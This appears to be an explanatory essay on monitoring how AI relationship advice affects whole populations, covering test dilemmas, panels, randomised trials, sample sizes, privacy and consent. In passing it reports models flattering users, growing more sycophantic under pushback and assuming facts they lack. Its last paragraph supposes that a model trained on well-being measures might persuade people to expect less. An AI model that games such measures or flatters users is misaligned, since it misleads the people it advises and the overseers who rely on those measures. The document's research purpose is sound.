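A company that tracked only severe cases would conclude that the new version was twice as safe. It is by that measure, but it also gives 10,000 more warnings, each of which may look reasonable. This could easily happen, because companies train their models specifically to avoid the severe replies they count. Training a model not to confirm delusions doesn't necessarily change how it interprets a husband's late nights at work.

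Severe cases would be more informative if all replies shifted together. Suppose replies follow a bell curve from trusting to distrustful, and the most distrustful 0.076% count as severe. If the whole curve moved by 0.1 standard deviations toward distrust, that share would rise to 0.107%. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases would rise from about 1,140 to about 1,600, a far larger increase than chance could explain.

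But the company still wouldn't know what had caused the increase. A slightly stricter classifier or an influx of users in crisis could produce much the same result, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't rule out similar explanations for the rise they found. The extremes of a distribution can also shift while the middle stays the same, as happened with body weight in Mississippi.

Counting mild cases helps detect aggregate harm, since the mild level on Sharma and colleagues' scale includes ordinary flattery. But a classifier that judges conversations one at a time would still miss that an AI gives slightly too many warnings if each warning looks sensible.

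### What the conversations leave out

The New York Times article about the leaked document is about a Manhattan hedge-fund worker, identified as Kyle, who for months has used ChatGPT and Claude to manage much of his dating life. According to Faisal, Kyle asks the chatbots to interpret messages from his dates and uploads transcripts of the dates to Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic can each see only part of this, so if both models made him slightly more suspicious, neither company could measure the combined effect.

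The people Kyle dates aren't counted as users, even though Claude has analysed what they said. A company can estimate how often its model sides with a user against a partner, but it can't tell from the transcript whether the partner deserved it or how the user treated them afterwards. It has even less information about people who have never used AI but now face different expectations.

Companies also mostly don't measure what people do after their conversations. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or other sources. It couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or who people would have asked if they hadn't used Claude. Some people said they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

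A person's history can be hard to see even within one product. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy, so the user who asked about a sister, then a colleague, then a friend would look like several unrelated people asking reasonable questions. Phang and colleagues did link conversations to accounts, and tracked about 6,000 heavy voice users for three months. Companies can therefore study users' histories, but they have to keep more sensitive data for longer.

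Clio's privacy rules also limit what Anthropic can compare. Tamkin and colleagues designed it without any analysis by location, so it can't show whether a default works well in one country and badly in another. They also left business customers, including developers who build apps on Claude, out of their published figures, so a companion app that ran on Claude would not have appeared in them.

Outside researchers conducted the studies of Character.AI and Replika described earlier, and they had only what people reported, posted or chose to share. Google DeepMind's five-day study of relationship advice was an experiment with recruited participants, so it doesn't show how Google's own assistant advises its users.

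### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include foreseeable negative effects on public health or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. A slow change in how people treat their partners could qualify, but the Act doesn't tell developers to measure such changes.

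Developers of these models must also report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. This duty is much better suited to catching a suicide than ten million quarrels that are each slightly colder, because none of those quarrels is a serious incident.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing aggregate harm. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, whether they have serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. It applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Lawmakers wrote it with social media, online shops and search engines in mind.

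California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report annually, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in danger or if the chatbot got better at detecting danger. The reports also don't have to cover small harms spread across many users, such as a chatbot giving a million people slightly worse advice about their marriages.

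## How effects on a whole population could be monitored

A company that counts only its model's worst replies can miss a small bias in the ordinary ones. Epidemiologists have long studied harms of this kind. They can't trace a death to a particular breath of polluted air, but they can estimate how many deaths air pollution causes by comparing large numbers of people over time. Parikh and colleagues propose studying AI in a similar way, while stressing that AI, unlike air pollution, can also do good.

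### What counts as exposure

Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from pollution research between ambient exposure, which is how much of a pollutant is in the shared air, and personal exposure, which is how much one person takes in. With AI, personal exposure means using it directly, for example by asking a chatbot about a quarrel. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions or people they know, whether or not they use AI themselves. A man whose wife consults a chatbot after every argument has ambient exposure even if he has never used one.

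A dose of chatbot use is harder to define than a dose of smoke. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate a more serious problem. Researchers therefore need to know how much people use AI, when they use it, and what for.

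The exposure also changes while researchers study it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from "product drift", where the provider replaces or removes the model. After either kind of drift, an old test result no longer describes what people are using, and researchers can't tell this from the result alone.

Most trials also assume that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Epidemiologists call such an effect interference. If a chatbot makes a man less willing to apologise, his wife may become less happy even though she is in the comparison group, and the trial would then underestimate the harm.

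Company logs cover only people who use the product, so they can't solve these problems. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. They also found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

A monitoring programme would need to test the advice models give, survey both users and non-users, run experiments to establish cause, and compare whole communities.

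### Putting the same dilemmas to every release

The cheapest form of monitoring would test the models without involving users. Researchers could write several hundred relationship dilemmas, put each one to every new model many times, and record how often it advises people to apologise, confront the other person, leave or wait. Most of the dilemmas would have no single right answer, but researchers could still compare these frequencies to see whether the advice had shifted between models.

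Won and Hu did something similar in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), using 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, split equally among work, friends, relationships and family. They had eight models choose among confronting someone, disengaging, and "redirection", which covers gentler approaches such as compromise or mediation.

| How the models received the questions | Confront | Disengage | Redirect |
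|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| Translated into 12 other languages | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |
| In English, with instructions to answer as a native speaker of one of those languages | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |

A company that tested its model only in English would overestimate how often the model tells users of other languages to confront people. Telling the model to answer as a native Korean speaker would not fix this. Won and Hu caution that their results don't show which advice would suit real Korean speakers better.

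The test should also record when a model avoids answering. In a dilemma from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a couple with two children have fought every day for six months, and one of them asks whether to try therapy or separate. A reply that both options have merit and only they can decide sounds respectful but gives them no help. A useful reply would compare the options and ask, for example, whether there is abuse and whether both partners are willing to try therapy.

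Monitors could also swap the husband and wife in a dilemma and see whether the advice changes. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports that a bias in women's favour was stronger in conflicts about communication and relationships than in other conflicts, in all four models tested. A bias that models share wouldn't cancel out just because people use different companies' models.

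Researchers could also count how often advice assumes facts the model doesn't have. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies about ambiguous situations, such as a friend who hasn't repaid a debt. All 24 of Gemini's replies included advice that assumed one interpretation, as did 23 of GPT's and 16 of Claude's.

Companies would need to repeat these tests with each release. In *The Moving Target* (2026), scores on a fixed set of 200 questions about trustworthiness changed by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points between successive versions of four open-source models. Outside researchers should keep some dilemmas secret, because a company could train its model on published ones.

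Tests that ask a single question also don't measure what happens when a user argues back, which seems to make models more sycophantic. Adding scripted replies would help, and so would having another model play the user. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal risks absent from the simulating model's training data.

### Following users and non-users

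These tests show what a model advises but not how the advice affects people. Researchers could survey the same people every few months about their trust in their partner, recent quarrels, apologies given and received, and separations. They would also ask what people think other couples do, since norms depend on those beliefs. The survey should include people who don't use AI and, where it is safe, the partners of people who do.

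Many participants in a year-long study would drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) started with 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 (37.1%) answered again about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. At that response rate, a study that needs 1,568 people at the end of a year has to recruit about 4,200. If the loneliest people were the most likely to drop out, the results would be biased, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that.

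Non-users are also becoming harder to find for comparison. Surveys cited by Akbulut and colleagues found that around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults use AI daily. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers at one company, only 36 developers had even a month without recorded AI use after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect that reaches both groups. Researchers should therefore start panels soon, and compare people who use different models or different amounts of AI, as well as users with non-users.

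People may behave differently if they know that researchers are recording their conversations, and those who agree to be recorded may not be typical of the population. Mitchell and colleagues consider well-being scores that a model infers from what people type to be only weak approximations unless researchers have validated them carefully, so unvalidated scores are a poor replacement for surveys.

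### Finding the cause

If heavy users in the panel grew more distrustful, researchers still wouldn't know whether AI was the reason. The best way to find out is to randomly assign some consenting users a new default and leave the rest with the old one. Technology companies routinely run tests like this, called A/B tests, but *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that medical trials often need a much longer follow-up. A test of relationship advice would also have to last for months.

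Researchers could also use the staggered regional release described earlier and analyse it with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in regions without the new default from the change in regions with it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applied this method to an AI writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada, with Australia as the comparison. The title suggests that a tool can change what people write without changing what they achieve, and a model's advice could similarly change a lot without affecting anyone's marriage.

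Researchers can also use sudden changes they didn't plan. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used another Claude model throughout. The share of their proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

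Hua could study the ban because GitHub already had public records from before it. Nobody keeps comparable records of quarrels, so researchers would have to start a panel before the next interruption. They would also need to measure an outcome that is not already near its limit. More than 90% of the programmers' proposals were already succeeding before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample of 2,019 proposals, authors had approved 95% themselves. A survey that asked married people whether they loved their spouse might have the same problem, because nearly everyone would say yes.

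According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users objected. A panel could also have tracked how losing the model affected people who confided in it. The restoration would have been less informative, because users chose whether to go back.

Experiments in which people give up AI altogether, such as the two-week one described earlier, can't isolate the effect of relationship advice.

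### Comparing whole communities

A trial that assigns individuals to different conditions can miss effects on their families and friends, including those who live far away. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional tone of people's Facebook posts and of posts by their friends in other cities where it wasn't raining. Rain is useful for this kind of study because people's moods can't affect the weather.

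To detect effects that spread from person to person, a company could randomly assign whole towns to three groups. Every user would get the new default in the first group, half would in the second, and none would in the third. Researchers would then survey a broad range of adults, including those who never use AI. If users who kept the old default changed more in the second group than in the third, they must have been affected through other people.

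People move between towns, marry someone from elsewhere and use other companies' models, which would make the towns more alike and hide part of the effect. Universities might have clearer boundaries, but students are a poor guide to how middle-aged couples behave.

### How many people a study needs

For a trial that assigns individuals, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

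The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

A trial that assigns towns needs more people, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. A thousand people from one town tell researchers less than a thousand people from all over the country. The number of people grows by a factor called the design effect:

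$$1 + (m - 1)c$$

Here *m* is the number of people surveyed in each town and *c* is the share of the variation in answers that lies between towns. If *c* is just 0.01 and researchers survey 1,000 people per town, the design effect is about 11.

| Effect size (*d*) | People per group, assigning individuals | Towns per group, with 1,000 people surveyed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 18 |
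| 0.02 | 39,200 | 431 |

The formula underestimates the number of towns needed when that number is very small, so the trial in the first row would need more than five. Surveying more people in each town hardly helps. Surveying 10,000 people per town instead of 1,000 would reduce the number of towns in the second row only from 18 to 16. Also surveying the same towns before the trial would help more, because researchers could then subtract differences that already existed.

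Surveying the 862 towns required in the last row is hardly realistic. For effects that small, researchers would do better to look for changes in records that already cover everyone, such as divorce registers, although these don't show whether the divorces were mistakes.

### False alarms and changes that averages hide

A monitoring programme would check many measures, and some would look alarming by chance. If researchers tested 20 independent measures after every release, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing had changed. Requiring stronger evidence, with a 0.25% risk for each measure, would take about 1.9 times as many people.

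Checking a trial repeatedly as answers come in also raises the chance of a false alarm. A researcher who looks ten times and stops at the first significant result has roughly a 19% chance of a false alarm, rather than 5%. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand which measures matter most, when they will look, and how strong the evidence has to be each time.

Trials should measure the spread and tails of the distribution as well as the average. A trial that compared only averages would not detect the 5% wider spread of distrust in the earlier example, however many people it included.

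If distrust follows a bell curve, detecting a 5% increase in its spread takes about 3,300 people per group. Detecting the same change by counting only the very distrustful people in each group takes about 12,000 people per group, because so few people are that distrustful. The count is still worth making because real distributions may not follow a bell curve, and very distrustful people are the most likely to come to harm.

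### From a change in advice to a decision

Suppose a company wants to replace its default model. Before it tests the new one, it publishes these rules:

- If the share of replies that advise leaving a partner changes by more than one percentage point in either direction, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the company will run a trial before the release.
- It will release the new model only if the trial rules out an increase of 0.02 standard deviations or more in users' distrust of their partners.
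- If the new model fails but people who left their partners are gladder to have left than under the old one, outside reviewers will decide what to do.

The 0.02 threshold is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. On the bell curve used earlier, a shift of that size would make about 110,000 more people in every 100 million very distrustful.

The company puts 600 dilemmas to each model 50 times, with these results:

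| Advice | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 30% | 29% |
| Confront | 25% | 25% |
| Leave | 10% | 12% |
| Wait | 35% | 34% |

Many monitoring systems would ignore this change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes a common measure called the Population Stability Index, which adds up the differences between two sets of shares:

$$\sum (\text{new} - \text{old}) \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{new}}{\text{old}}\right)$$

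For these figures it is about 0.004, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. But if 5 million people a day asked about similar situations, the new model would tell 100,000 more of them to leave.

The change has a standard deviation of 15 points across dilemmas, which gives the two-point rise a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the company has to run the trial. All of the increase comes from dilemmas with no sign of violence or control, so the new model isn't simply better at recognising dangerous partners.

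In the trial, 39,200 consenting users in each group complete a survey after three months. Distrust is 0.03 standard deviations higher with the new model (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.044). People who left their partners are no gladder about leaving than those who left under the old model, so the company can't release the new one. The trial is too small to show whether separations increased. If 0.5% of couples would normally separate in three months, it would have at least an 80% chance of detecting only a relative increase of about 28% or more.

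The company then trains the model to ask how the partner would describe the problem before it suggests leaving. The share of replies that advise leaving returns to about 10%. In a second trial, the estimated effect on distrust is 0.003, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.017. This is low enough to pass, so the company releases the model, starting in randomly chosen towns. The company also follows people for another year, because effects that seem negligible after three months may still accumulate.

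The threshold matters most when the result is inconvenient. If the company could choose the threshold after the first trial, someone would probably argue that 0.03 is tiny and that competitors were about to release their own models.

### Privacy

Linking people's conversations to surveys about their marriages would create a very sensitive dataset, including details about partners who never agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues note that people may disclose more in conversation than they meant to, even if researchers remove their names. They recommend "dynamic consent", in which researchers ask for consent again as a study changes instead of relying on a form signed at the start.

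Much of the programme doesn't need such data. The dilemmas involve no users, and most trials need only a record of which version of a model each person had and how they answered a survey. Researchers can also add random noise to an answer before it leaves a person's phone, a technique called local differential privacy. For example, the phone could toss a virtual coin and send the true answer on heads or a random yes or no on tails. Nobody could be sure what any one person had answered, but researchers could still estimate the total. If about 10% of people would truthfully say yes, researchers would need roughly nine times as many participants to get the same precision as without the noise.

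### Experiments without consent

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues wanted to know whether emotions spread between friends online. For some users, they left out some of the friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, some that contained negative words. For comparison groups, they left out a similar number of posts at random.

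When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, they used slightly fewer positive words, a decrease of about one word in a thousand (*d* = 0.02). Showing them fewer negative posts also slightly reduced their use of negative words. The smallest published effect, a widely quoted 0.001, is probably a misprint, because the statistics reported with it imply about 0.01. The researchers counted words and didn't ask anyone how they felt, so people may have changed their tone more than their mood.

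The study caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. The journal's editor, Verma, soon responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow US rules on research with human subjects, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent.

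Kramer defended the study's purpose in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users' Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014), saying that Facebook cared about its emotional impact and wanted to investigate a common worry that friends' happy posts made people feel left out. That was a good reason to do the research, but it didn't justify doing it secretly.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran into similar trouble more recently. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes how they posted AI-written messages in a debating forum whose members didn't know about the experiment. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments over four months. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results after the backlash.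 The experiment therefore intruded on the forum's members without adding to public knowledge.

Companies can still have good reason to experiment. A company that gives everyone a new default at once also exposes them to something untested, but without a comparison group that could reveal harm. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes research by Meyer and others in which people objected to randomly comparing two acceptable policies but not to imposing either one on everybody. *Bit by Bit* mentions a worry that the criticism of Facebook led companies to stop talking about such experiments while continuing to run them.

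When companies test different versions of an assistant that gives relationship advice, they should ask people to opt in, explain that they may get a different version, and let them leave at any time. If knowing exactly what differs would change people's answers, companies can wait until the end of the test to tell them. No group should get a version that the company expects to be harmful.

Consent is harder to get when the company assigns whole towns to different defaults, because non-users and partners can't opt out of the advice other people get. That is a reason to test only defaults that have already passed a trial with volunteers, announce the town trials publicly, and have an independent ethics board approve them. Survey respondents can still consent for themselves.

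### Companies as their own judges

A company that finds its product harms people has a strong incentive to stop studying the harm. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes a 2020 study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents cited in a lawsuit. The filings allege that Meta then called off further research, although an employee insisted the findings were valid. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The underlying documents weren't public at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

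DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that a company reporting on itself decides what counts as a harm. They want independent researchers to have continuing access to deployed AI systems in all the languages those systems serve. Published protocols would also help: if Meta had registered its method and criteria for success in advance, it would have been much harder for the company to suppress a sound study, or for critics to accuse it of suppression for dropping a flawed one.

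Outside researchers may soon have some access to OpenAI's data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study the risks that the Act covers. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far it covers ordinary chat, where people ask about their partners. According to DeVerna and colleagues, large platforms have also fallen well short of what EU law already requires.

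Outside researchers can do some of this monitoring without a company's permission. They can put dilemmas to public models, recruit their own panels and prepare to study the next sudden outage or update. A company's cooperation matters most for randomising the default across a large share of a product's users, which outsiders can't do.

### Monitoring as a way to steer people

A company that learned exactly how its defaults affected marriages would also know how to influence them. It might use that knowledge to reduce divorces at a government's request, or to encourage the kind of loneliness that keeps people talking to a chatbot. Even a well-meaning company might start steering users toward its own idea of a good relationship.

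This influence would exist even if the company refused to measure it, but the company can make it harder to abuse by publishing its measures and results and keeping the data away from staff responsible for increasing use. It can also investigate changes in either direction, scrutinizing excessive advice to stay as closely as excessive advice to leave. An outside panel with people from different cultures and religions could help choose the thresholds, since these involve disputed values.

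A rule that flags only change has a weakness, because it uses the old model as the standard. If that model already flattered everyone, the rule would flag a better one. The company should therefore also compare both models with what thoughtful people advise and with the judgments users and their partners make months later.

Mitchell and colleagues would go further and use long-term measures of people's well-being as feedback in training. This could correct the tendency to reward whatever pleases people in the moment. But training a model to improve these measures might make them unreliable as a check on its influence. For example, a model might learn to get people to report happier marriages by giving them better advice or by persuading them to expect less.
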